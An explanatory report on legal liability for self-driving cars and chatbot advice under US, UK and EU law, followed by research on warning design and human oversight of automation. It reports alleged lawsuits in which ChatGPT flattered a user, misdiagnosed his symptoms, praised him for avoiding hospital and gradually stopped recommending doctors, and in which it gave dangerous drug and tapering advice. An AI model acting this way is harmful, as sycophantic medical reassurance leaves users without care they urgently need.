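In the United States, a jury decides after a crash how far the driver was entitled to rely on the car. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle this in advance. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving if the vehicle can travel safely and legally on its own. While the authorised feature is driving, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for how the car drives, such as for speeding or running a red light. If the car signals the user to take over, the immunity ends after the user has been given time to respond.

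The immunity covers criminal offences. Compensation falls under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which requires the insurer to pay people hurt in an accident that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else responsible. An injured person does not have to prove a design defect first, a process that took more than four years from filing to verdict in the Florida lawsuit.

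None of this would have helped McGee, because under the 2024 Act a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and no person is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to stepping in immediately. Driver assistance by definition requires the driver to monitor the road all the time, so it fails the second condition. British law therefore treats a person using Autopilot as the driver, however much of the driving the car does. If that driver is hurt and sues the maker, British courts can reduce the damages by whatever share they think fair, but a driver who was half or more at fault can still recover damages.

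A good reason for drawing the line there is that a person with a duty to watch should not have immunity for failing to. But the line leaves the full duty with the people who, given the evidence about complacency, are likely to find it hardest to perform.

The Act does address one of the complaints about Tesla by making it an offence for a business to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can safely drive itself without monitoring. Benavides and Angulo could not sue over such statements because they had never relied on them, but a British prosecutor would not have to show that anyone had. In 2025 the government aimed to bring the Act fully into operation in the second half of 2027, so the courts have had little chance to decide whether using a name like "Autopilot" is an offence.

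## Injury after following a chatbot's advice: what a claimant must show

A chatbot can injure someone only through what the person does, or fails to do, after reading its answer, so the claimant must first establish how the law classifies that answer. If it comes from a product, the maker can be strictly liable for a defect. If it is a service, like a consultation, the claimant usually has to prove carelessness. If it is information, like the contents of a book, American courts may protect it so strongly that the claim fails even though the advice was wrong.

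### Mushrooms and aeronautical charts

The leading American case on dangerous information is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had judged safe using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled for the publisher. It treated the physical book as a product, but not the ideas in it. It reasoned that people would share fewer ideas if they were liable even for mistakes they made without carelessness.

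The injured readers cited earlier cases in which courts had held Jeppesen, an aeronautical chart company, strictly liable for crashes. In *Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen* (1981), the figures on the chart were correct, but two drawings on it used different scales without making this obvious. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the chart accurately reproduced a dangerous government landing procedure. The Ninth Circuit said these cases were different because a chart is a technical tool like a compass, while a mushroom guide is like a book about how to use a compass.

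A chatbot partly resembles both a book and an instrument. ChatGPT can assess a user's own blood pressure readings, as an instrument might, whereas a mushroom guide gives every reader the same text. But it also answers questions about scripture and politics in ordinary prose, which is closer to what a book does. The court remarked in passing that software might count as a product if it fails to yield the result for which it was designed. The parties could therefore dispute what a general-purpose chatbot is designed to do.

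The mushroom case is less useful to a chatbot's maker in a negligence claim. Putnam bought finished copies of the guide from a British publisher and neither wrote nor edited it. The court held that a publisher has no duty to check what its authors write. OpenAI trained the model that composes ChatGPT's answers, so it is closer to the authors, whose liability the court did not decide.

### The Garcia ruling and what followed

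Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, a company whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let the case proceed. According to *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, by the law firm Winston & Strawn, Conway treated the app as a product so long as the alleged defect came from its design rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

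The companies had also argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. Judge Conway said the companies "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM" are speech, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025). But she left the argument open. *The Listener's First Amendment* quotes her as "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage, and she let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive speech.

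*The Warning Label*, by scenarica, reports that *Garcia* settled before an appeal court could review the ruling. A trial judge's decision on whether a lawsuit may proceed does not bind other courts, and it assumes the claimant's allegations are true. Later claimants can still use *Garcia* to get around the mushroom case by challenging the chatbot's design rather than any particular sentence.

The rulings of 2026 have not settled what a claimant must show. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes a February order that put twelve lawsuits about psychological harm before one San Francisco court without deciding them. In April a federal judge refused to pause a separate case over a death, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. In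 July a Delaware judge let a defamation claim over Google's chatbot go ahead but avoided the novel questions, according to Claims Journal (2026). Google argues in a motion that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability, as summarised in Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

Section 230, a 1996 US law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It protects a forum if a member posts dangerous medical advice. It is a weaker defence for a chatbot's maker, because the chatbot composes the advice itself and the law does not protect a company for content it helped to create. The maker would have a better argument if the chatbot had only quoted a website.

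Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, writes that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. *Garcia* does not support this claim, because Character Technologies did not raise the defence there. *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, by the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, more cautiously describes Section 230's role as diminished.

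### What Scott Winters alleges

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). Winters nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. He says that doctors had largely dismissed his health problems since 2022 and that he began using ChatGPT-4o in June 2024.

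Everything in the timeline below is an allegation from Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), which his lawyers filed to open the case.

| Date | What Winters alleges |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | He asks about numbness in his thigh. ChatGPT lists possible causes and advises him to consult a healthcare provider. |
| From February 2025 | ChatGPT interprets his test results and drafts treatment plans. It advises him to see a professional less and less often. |
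| 4 June 2025 | He has a dizzy spell and enters his blood pressure. ChatGPT says his vital signs are normal. |
| 8 June | Dizziness forces him to stop in the middle of a sermon. Emergency staff examine him and say he appears stable. |
| Soon after | ChatGPT diagnoses dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and approves of his resting in a recliner. |
| 10 June | Too dizzy to stand, he crawls to the bathroom. ChatGPT explains how to get back to the recliner and does not tell him to get help. |
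| June | He writes that people at his church think he is "crazy for not going to the hospital". ChatGPT calls his choice "incredibly brave". |
| Hours before the emergency | He mentions tenderness in his groin. ChatGPT says it is "not something dangerous". |
| 13 July | He calls 911. Doctors find massive clots in both lungs and attribute them to lack of movement. |

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should rely on it in place of medical care, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice* (2026). The company also says that treating chatbots as "the whole story behind people's medical decisions" oversimplifies the issue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*. Winters wants damages and a halt to ChatGPT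 Health until independent auditors consider it safe.

The lawsuit is at an early stage, and no court has found its allegations to be true. His lawyers chose which messages to quote, so the full log could make ChatGPT look better or worse.

Parts of Winters's complaint seem to come from other lawsuits. In the design-defect claim, his lawyers write that consumers would not expect a chatbot to encourage "delusional and conspiratorial convictions", but Winters does not say this happened to him. They also rely on statutes about claims that survive a person's death, although he is alive. Lawyers can usually correct such errors, but the first one matters because he will have to say what safety an ordinary user expects from answers about dizziness.

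### Whether he would have gone to a doctor

Winters has to show that a better answer would probably have changed what he did, and that doctors could then have prevented the injury or made it less severe.

The chat log is his best evidence of what he would have done if ChatGPT had told him to seek professional care. He says he repeatedly asked it, even in the days before the emergency, whether it was certain that he did not need such care, so he was presumably open to being told to get it. He also says he followed its other instructions faithfully, and he called 911 himself when his symptoms became severe.

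OpenAI can reply that Winters already distrusted doctors and had spent many hours researching his symptoms online before he used ChatGPT. His family and his church urged him to get help, and he didn't. If they could not persuade him, perhaps a chatbot could not have either. Winters would answer that he trusted ChatGPT more than them. That answer helps him prove causation, but it makes it harder to show that his trust was reasonable.

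The medical evidence is less straightforward because the complaint contains two explanations of what went wrong. The first is that weeks in a recliner caused Winters's clots, and the second is that his dizziness may have come from smaller clots that ChatGPT mistook for dysautonomia. Winters favours the second in Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, where he says he had serious symptoms of an embolism for six weeks.

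If the recliner caused the clots, ChatGPT's approval of it matters a great deal, but a doctor who examined him in early June might have found nothing. He also says dizziness made it too difficult to move around, so he might have stayed in the chair without any advice. If the first dizzy spells were already small clots, ChatGPT did not cause the illness, but a hospital might have caught it five weeks earlier. Both explanations may be partly true, since someone with small clots may develop larger ones by sitting still. His experts will need to say which advice or delay affected the outcome.

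A claim with several uncertain steps can fail even when each step is likely. Suppose there is a 65% chance that Winters would have gone to hospital if ChatGPT had told him to, and a 75% chance that doctors would then have found and treated the clots in time. The chance of both is about 49%, just short of the "more likely than not" standard that courts generally require. In practice, jurors may consider each step separately, find both likely, and decide for him.

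The answer about his groin looks like the clearest mistake, because pain there can be a sign of a clot in a leg vein. But by then only hours remained to act. An equally bad answer on 10 June, when there was more time, may help his case more, even though the symptoms were harder to interpret then.

### Whether it was reasonable to trust the answers

Winters can more easily justify trusting ChatGPT in early June than in July. Emergency staff had just told him that he appeared stable, and ChatGPT's answer was consistent with that. ChatGPT had his laboratory results, history and blood pressure readings, and it explained its reasoning in medical terms. He had no obvious way to tell that the diagnosis was wrong.

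His position weakened as the evidence against the answers grew. He could not walk to the bathroom, and his wife is a registered nurse. He had also noticed that ChatGPT discouraged medication after the collapse in church but then recommended drugs. He challenged the contradiction but accepted ChatGPT's explanation.

His lawyers argue that the design undermined his judgment. ChatGPT stored what he had told it about his faith and used religious language to reassure him, for example by calling his exercises "a form of worship". If a jury accepts that this made him more trusting, OpenAI will find it harder to blame him for that trust. But his repeated questions show that he still had doubts, and people he knew were telling him what to do about them.

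If Winters was careless, California's pure comparative fault rule would reduce his damages without ending his claim. But he lives in Florida, and his most recent church was in North Carolina, which still bars a negligence claim if the injured person was at all at fault. If he were found 40% at fault, he would recover 60% of his damages under California law and probably nothing under North Carolina law, so the choice of state could be decisive. OpenAI's own terms of use specify California law, which may help him keep the claim under California law.

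### Labels and terms of use

Winters says ChatGPT carried only a small label: "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info." OpenAI can use the label to argue both that it warned him and that he should have checked. The label is true, but it omits how often the mistakes concern emergencies and what can happen if a user follows one. A patient could read it every day and still believe a detailed answer about his own symptoms. Tech Justice Law's complaint includes a graph that purports to show ChatGPT recommending a health professional less often as Winters used it more. If the full log confirms this, the label will look much weaker as a defense, because the more specific warnings became rarer when he needed them most.

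OpenAI's terms of use at the time also told users not to rely on the output as a substitute for professional advice, and capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 and the amount the user had paid in the previous twelve months. Winters bought a subscription only in June 2025, so the cap would probably limit him to $100. The terms required private arbitration for most disputes, which would keep the case from a jury if OpenAI invoked the clause and a court enforced it.

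Whether the cap works depends partly on whether ChatGPT is a product. California courts do not let a maker use a contract to escape strict liability for physical injury, a rule they applied to Ford and one of its dealers in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964). They sometimes enforce a waiver of ordinary negligence, for instance against a gym member, but not for services as essential as a hospital's. If ChatGPT is only a service, OpenAI will argue that it is more like a gym than a hospital. Its promotion of ChatGPT for health questions would make that harder to argue.

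Winters says that on 29 October 2025 OpenAI changed its policies to prohibit users from getting personalised medical advice without a licensed professional involved. He was injured that July, so he cannot have broken the new rule. His lawyers want to use the change to show that OpenAI could have acted earlier. California courts generally do not admit later precautions as evidence of negligence, so that companies are not afraid to take them, but the state's Supreme Court allowed them in strict liability cases in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974).

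### The case for Winters and the case for OpenAI

Winters's strongest argument is about how ChatGPT behaved over months. A single wrong diagnosis resembles a mistake in a book, but that comparison is harder to make for a product that remembers a man's fears, praises him for staying at home and gradually stops mentioning doctors. He can also argue that OpenAI had the means to do better, because it already used automated checks to block requests for copyrighted song lyrics.

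California's rules on defective design also help Winters. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that a design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. OpenAI would have to bring evidence about people who saw a doctor in time because of ChatGPT, and explain why those benefits required the features he criticises.

OpenAI's best reply is that the design affected him only through the meaning of the words. The memory and the friendly tone would have been harmless without the sentences about dysautonomia and the recliner. On this view, calling the defect "design" is just a way to sue over information that the mushroom case protects. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* adds that developers facing broad liability would restrict what chatbots can say, starting with some of the most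 useful information. Losing that information would hurt people who cannot easily see a doctor.

This argument is strong against a claim that any wrong answer is a defect. It is weaker against a claim that ChatGPT should have kept urging medical help for a man who was unable to stand, because that would have added a sentence without suppressing any information. Law360's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) lists a feasible alternative design among the traditional requirements that still limit these lawsuits. Winters has a better chance of meeting this requirement if he proposes a narrower alternative. His lawyers also propose "hard stops" for conversations about medical care, which would cut off many people with harmless questions.

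The complaint also cites the triage test of ChatGPT Health. That test is weak evidence here because it covered a later product, and the emergencies that product missed involved asthma and diabetes.

His lawyers also argue that OpenAI practised medicine without a licence. If a company breaks a safety law and causes the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent, California courts can presume that it was careless, and the company has to rebut this. The lawyers cite the general ban on unlicensed practice and a law on AI systems that imply they have a medical licence, which took effect on 1 January 2026, almost six months after the embolism. A court would have to decide whether a company practises medicine when its software answers a patient's questions. ChatGPT's suggestions about particular drugs and doses help Winters's case more than its general reassurance does.

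### Other lawsuits over advice

Causation is easier to prove when a chatbot tells someone to do something dangerous than when it persuades them not to act. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If they prove that she followed the schedule, they will not have to speculate about whether she would have gone to a hospital. They may still have to show that she would not have stopped the drug anyway.

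Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports a mother's claim that ChatGPT gave her son false information about drugs before his death. OpenAI replied that he had used an earlier version that is no longer available. Replacing that version with an improved one makes the original harder to test, but does not excuse any defect in it.

The user's own fault will probably be a bigger issue in David Rosenthal's lawsuit than in Winters's case. Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and gave him dosage instructions before he was hospitalized with mental health problems. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports that, by his account, ChatGPT also reassured him when he chose to ignore his doctor. Winters had no doctor's advice about the dizziness, only the emergency staff's view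 that he appeared stable.

In a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The people he shot had not relied on anything ChatGPT said, so the case is of little help in judging a claim by someone who trusted its advice. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) describes a business owner who did rely on ChatGPT and blames it for defective confidentiality agreements. His loss was purely financial, though, and strict product liability in the United States generally does not cover such losses.

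### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has settled by legislation part of what is disputed in the United States. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) defines software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet, and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not carelessness. The damage can be a physical injury or medically recognised harm to mental health.

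A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the maker presents it, its foreseeable uses, the needs of the people it is meant for, and how any ability to keep learning affects it. If the product's purpose is to prevent harm, they must also consider its failure to do so. This last factor suits a smoke alarm or an avalanche app better than a general chatbot. Because no detector catches everything, the factor cannot sensibly mean that every miss is a defect.

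Under the Directive, if claimants present enough evidence to make their case plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. For a chatbot, that could include safety tests and the hidden instructions in use at the time. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm.

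A court must also presume that a defect caused the damage if the product was defective and such defects typically cause that kind of damage. If technical complexity makes the defect, the causal link or both excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume them once the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

They would help someone like Winters more in proving what went wrong with the software than in proving what he would have done himself. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily show why a model stopped recommending doctors, so the rule about complexity fits that problem well. The uncertainty about whether he would have gone to hospital concerns ordinary human behaviour, and he is the best source of evidence about it.

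Terms of use protect a company much less under the Directive, which forbids a maker to limit or exclude this liability by contract. According to its preamble, warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. National courts can still reduce or refuse damages if the injured person was at fault. If someone else's act also contributed to the injury, such as a friend playing down the symptoms, the maker remains liable to the injured person in full.

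The Directive leaves some doubt about whether it covers pure advice. Its preamble says that information, such as the content of e-books and media files, is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice had already ruled in *VI v Krone* (2021), under the earlier 1985 directive, that a bad health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed it had a toxic reaction.

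The Directive is probably best read as covering a chatbot's answers, because the software is the product and producing answers is how it works. A health chatbot that turns a patient's symptoms into dangerous reassurance is not working properly, unlike an e-book reader that correctly displays a false sentence. The chatbot's maker will argue that its answers are just information, like the newspaper column. A court could accept that argument, particularly for a chatbot that only repeats a source accurately, and the Court of Justice has not yet decided a case under the new text.

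A chatbot that was on the market before the new rules start to apply on 9 December 2026 stays under the older rules, which do not mention software. But a substantial modification can make it count as a new product, so a company that replaces the underlying model in 2027 would probably bring its chatbot under the new rules. It is less clear how small an update could have the same effect.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt national laws that carry out the Directive. The German government approved a bill for this in December 2025. A claimant needs to check the relevant country's law, because people generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, even if their government misses the deadline. In that case, national courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as the wording of that law allows.

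The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have added disclosure duties and a presumption of causation to negligence claims, including claims against organisations that use AI. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. The Product Liability Directive covers makers, importers and some sellers, but not a hospital that merely uses a chatbot to advise its patients. A patient seeking compensation from the hospital therefore still depends on national negligence or contract law, without the new presumptions.

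## Designing warnings and shared control so that people keep checking

Courts decide who pays for an injury, but preventing the next one requires changing the product or how people use it. Safety engineers first remove the danger if they can, then guard people against what they cannot remove, and warn only about what remains. EU machinery law requires manufacturers to follow this order. Warnings come last because a warning helps only if someone notices it, believes it and acts in time.

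Tesla could have removed the danger at Key Largo with software that prevented Autopilot from running on a county road. Emergency brakes that responded to the parked Tahoe would have been a guard, and a chime telling McGee to look up would have been a warning. Crash records support ranking the guard above the warning. Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, found that collision warning alone reduced the rate at which cars ran into the vehicle ahead by 27%, while warning combined with automatic braking reduced it by 50%. For crashes with injuries, the reductions were 20% and 56%. A warning is worth having, but drivers lose much of the benefit if they have to brake themselves.

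Designers still need warnings because many dangers are inherent in the activity. An avalanche app that ruled out every slope would keep its users safe, but people would soon stop using it.

### Setting the threshold

The designer of a warning has to set a threshold for how strong the evidence of danger must be before the alarm sounds. Suppose one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, and the detector is good. Its readings follow a bell curve in both safe and dangerous situations, but average three standard deviations higher in dangerous ones (a standard deviation measures how much the readings vary). The table shows what happens in 100,000 situations, 100 of them dangerous, when the threshold is one, two or three standard deviations above the average safe reading.

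| Threshold | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | False alarms | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 2 | 15,850 | 0.6% |
| Middle | 84 | 16 | 2,273 | 3.6% |
| High | 50 | 50 | 135 | 27% |

Even with the high threshold, which misses half the dangers, almost three quarters of the warnings are false. The detector gives a false alarm in only about one in 740 safe situations, but safe situations are so common that the false alarms outnumber all the dangers.

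People answer alarms less often when more of them are false. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people working on another task alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. This is a poor strategy if the alarms all sound the same and the stakes don't change, because if one alarm is worth answering, they all are.

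A designer who ignores this adjustment may choose the wrong threshold. Suppose users respond to 40% of warnings at the low threshold, 80% at the middle one and 95% at the high one. They would then avert about 39, 67 and 48 of the 100 dangers. Users avert the fewest dangers at the low threshold, even though it detects the most. These response rates are invented, and a maker would have to measure the real ones.

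False alarms do not always make people ignore true alarms or respond to them later. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, analysed 495 alerts about aircraft on conflicting paths, 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts, but there was no sign that they ignored true ones or responded later. They had often redirected the aircraft before the alert sounded. Controllers can also check each alert against the aircraft on their screens, while a driver who hears an unexplained chime may be unable to check what it means.

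Raising the threshold until false alarms stop being annoying also produces misses, which people are worse at catching. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 participants supervised several automated displays that were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. Participants failed to notice misses about 2.5 times as often as false alarms, and they noticed fewer failures of both kinds when the workload was high. People have to go looking for a miss, because no alarm draws their attention to it. Designers therefore have good reason to tolerate more false alarms than users would choose, as long as users still respond to them.

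### Graded warnings

A two-state alarm gives the same signal whether a reading is just above the threshold or far above it, while a graded alarm shows how likely the danger is. With the detector in the table, a designer could show a red warning above the high threshold and an amber one between the middle and high thresholds. About 27% of the red warnings would be real, but only 1.6% of the amber ones. A two-state alarm at the middle threshold would make the same sound in both cases, and 3.6% of its alarms would be real.

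Lowering the threshold from middle to low adds little, because only 0.1% of the extra warnings would be real. That is exactly the base rate, so they would give the user no information.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, tested graded alarms on people doing a tracking task while monitoring a set of numbers. They concluded that colours or spoken phrases indicating likelihood can help people divide their attention between tasks, without necessarily adding to the mental load. The main risk is that users learn to ignore amber warnings and so miss half the dangers, as they would with a single alarm at the high threshold. Grades also take time to interpret, so they suit an avalanche forecast better than a car warning given half a second before a collision.

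### Handing the task back from time to time

Better warnings do little about the dangers an assistant misses, which people have to find themselves. One way to keep people checking is to return the automated task to them occasionally. Researchers tried this in the 1990s with the kind of flight simulation used in the 1993 experiment. Participants supervised the automated engine monitor for three half-hour sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been missing too many failures took over.

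All the groups noticed few failures in the first 40 minutes. Two groups then had ten minutes of manual control. Afterward, both noticed significantly more failures than the people whose monitor had stayed automated, and the benefit lasted into the remaining 40 minutes.

A later experiment, reported in Jones (2007), *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, was less encouraging. Students got the task back for only five minutes at a time, after about 20 minutes of automation. They noticed more malfunctions and responded faster during those five minutes, but the improvement disappeared when the automation resumed. Five minutes may be too short. The experiment is also weak evidence against the method because it had only nine students in each of its six conditions.

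Frequent switching between manual and automated control does not seem to harm performance, at least in the laboratory. In the first experiment in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), participants switched every ten minutes and performed about as well after the automation as before it. Each group again had only six people.

Handing a task back to a person has a drawback if the machine does it better. The handover can also be dangerous, as it was for the half of de Waard's drivers who never took over. A control room can schedule handovers for quiet periods, and a car could ask the driver to steer for the first ten minutes of a trip, but neither should return control for practice during an emergency. Regular practice may also preserve skill. Manzey and colleagues found that people had trouble returning to manual work after using the most automated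 of three aids, which carried out the repairs itself.

### Training with failures

Letting people experience an assistant's failure takes more effort than telling them it can fail, but it works better. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this with the space-capsule task. People who had seen the aid fail in training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been told that it might fail. Only about five of the 24 people then followed a wrong diagnosis, which is too few to show whether the training prevented such errors.

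People may learn to expect only the type of failure they have experienced. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained some of their 24 participants with an aid that sometimes missed a fault. These participants later watched more carefully for faults that triggered no alarm and made fewer omission errors. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more than the other participants did, and they made about as many commission errors.

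A hospital that wants its doctors to question an AI system's advice should therefore train them on cases where the system gives wrong advice, as well as cases where it overlooks findings. Neither experiment shows whether the benefit lasts for months, let alone through years of good results. People who see too many staged failures in training may also stop using an assistant that would have protected them.

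Training is also impractical for most consumer products. Pilots and nurses can spend a day in a simulator, but few people would do that for a hiking app.

### Showing the evidence and making it easy to check

An assistant can let people check its output by showing the information behind it, such as the radar picture or the snow measurements. But the space-capsule experiments show that people may not look, or may look without taking anything in.

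The evidence is more useful if people can check it easily. In the earlier example of an assistant that misses 1% of dangers, checking when it gave no warning prevented an average of 0.9 units of harm, but the burden of checking was equivalent to 5 units. If the designer puts the relevant reading next to the assistant's conclusion and this burden falls to 0.5, the check becomes worthwhile. A reminder to be careful can't have this effect because it doesn't make checking easier.

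Automating more of the work can also free people to check. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment with an aid that carried out repairs unless the person vetoed them. People using it spent more time verifying its diagnoses than people whose aid left the repairs to them. The groups differed in time pressure, and practice effects were strong, so the reason for the difference is unclear, but the result is a reason not to assume that more manual work always makes people more attentive.

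### Monitoring the driver

A car can check for signs that its driver is paying attention, using a sensor in the steering wheel to detect the driver's hands and a camera to follow the driver's eyes. If the driver seems inattentive, the car can show a message, then sound a chime or vibrate the seat, and finally slow down and prevent driver assistance from resuming. The Tesla drivers in the month-long study answered most of their warnings with a quick nudge of the wheel, which is harder to get away with when a camera is also watching their eyes.

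In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested how well such reminders work. For 30 minutes on a test track, drivers supervised a car that steered and kept its distance almost perfectly. The car ahead then changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a large rubbish bag, which the driver had to avoid. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the obstacle. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits beforehand.

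These drivers had seen the obstacle but did not realise in time that they had to act. Driver monitoring can therefore prevent crashes like McGee's, where the driver was looking for a phone, but it does much less for a driver who is watching the road and expects the car to respond. The test drivers had spent only half an hour with the car, but it performed well in that time, and that was apparently enough for them to expect it to respond.

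Monitoring has other drawbacks. Drivers dislike false reminders as much as any other false alarm, and some object to a camera pointed at their face. The effect of monitoring also depends on what happens when the driver keeps ignoring the reminders. A lockout for the rest of the day would have given McGee a stronger reason to look up than one he could cancel at the roadside. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated 14 driver-assistance systems on their safeguards against misuse and inattention, and found only one acceptable.

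### Leaving the person a real choice

Engineers put removing the danger first, but with an assistant that can mean removing the person's options. An app that hides every dangerous route prevents some accidents, but if it leaves only one route, the hiker has no real choice. The drone study suggests that people in that position feel less responsible for what happens.

Keeping a dangerous option available just to make people feel involved would be hard to justify to anyone injured by taking it. If the software is reliably better at recognising bad routes and the hiker has nothing to add, the app should hide those routes, and the app's maker should accept having made that decision. Design is harder when the hiker can see something the software cannot detect, such as fresh cracks in the snow. The hiker then needs at least two real alternatives, one of which may be to stop, and enough time to choose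 between them.

Designers often leave the person to watch software that makes nearly all the decisions. Sharpe and colleagues call this passive monitoring perhaps the worst fit for human attention. They would rather rotate people between tasks, or have the system adapt to the operator's state, than train people to concentrate for longer. They also note that the field has no agreed limit on how long someone should monitor without a break, and call for experiments that compare their approach with training.

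### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must supply it in a way that enables its human overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. All of these duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

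These duties do not apply yet. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include the triage of emergency patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as certain medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly, except for some used by public authorities. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records two missed deadlines for these standards and only one published standard, on quality management.

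Many safety assistants will remain outside Article 14. A hiking app or a general chatbot is usually not high-risk under the Act. Cars come under their own safety legislation, and Article 14 does not apply to them directly. The 2026 amendment put machinery in the same position, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* obliges the European Commission to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules. Those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

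Article 14's wording about awareness is weak, given the evidence that instructions do little to prevent automation bias. A provider might try to satisfy it with a paragraph in the manual. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act's focus on providers for not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias, and sees difficulties in enforcing a duty of awareness. But Article 14 also requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, including under reasonably foreseeable misuse. A regulator challenging a badly designed display would do better to rely on that requirement, because whether people notice the system's failures is easier to test than whether they "remain aware" of a tendency to over-rely on it.

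### Testing before release

Such an experiment has to give participants other work to do while they supervise the assistant. In a 1993 experiment, participants with nothing else to do noticed almost every failure, so a maker who tests an assistant on people with a single task will greatly overestimate how well people supervise it. The failures also have to be rare, and participants should not know when to expect one.

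Testing whether people notice rare failures takes many participants. A person who has just caught one failure will look harder for the next, so each participant provides only one fully useful result. A maker needs about 100 participants to estimate, to within ten percentage points, the share of people who notice a failure. To reliably detect whether a new display has raised that share from 50% to 65%, it needs about 170 people for each version. Many of the experiments on complacency had 24 participants in total.

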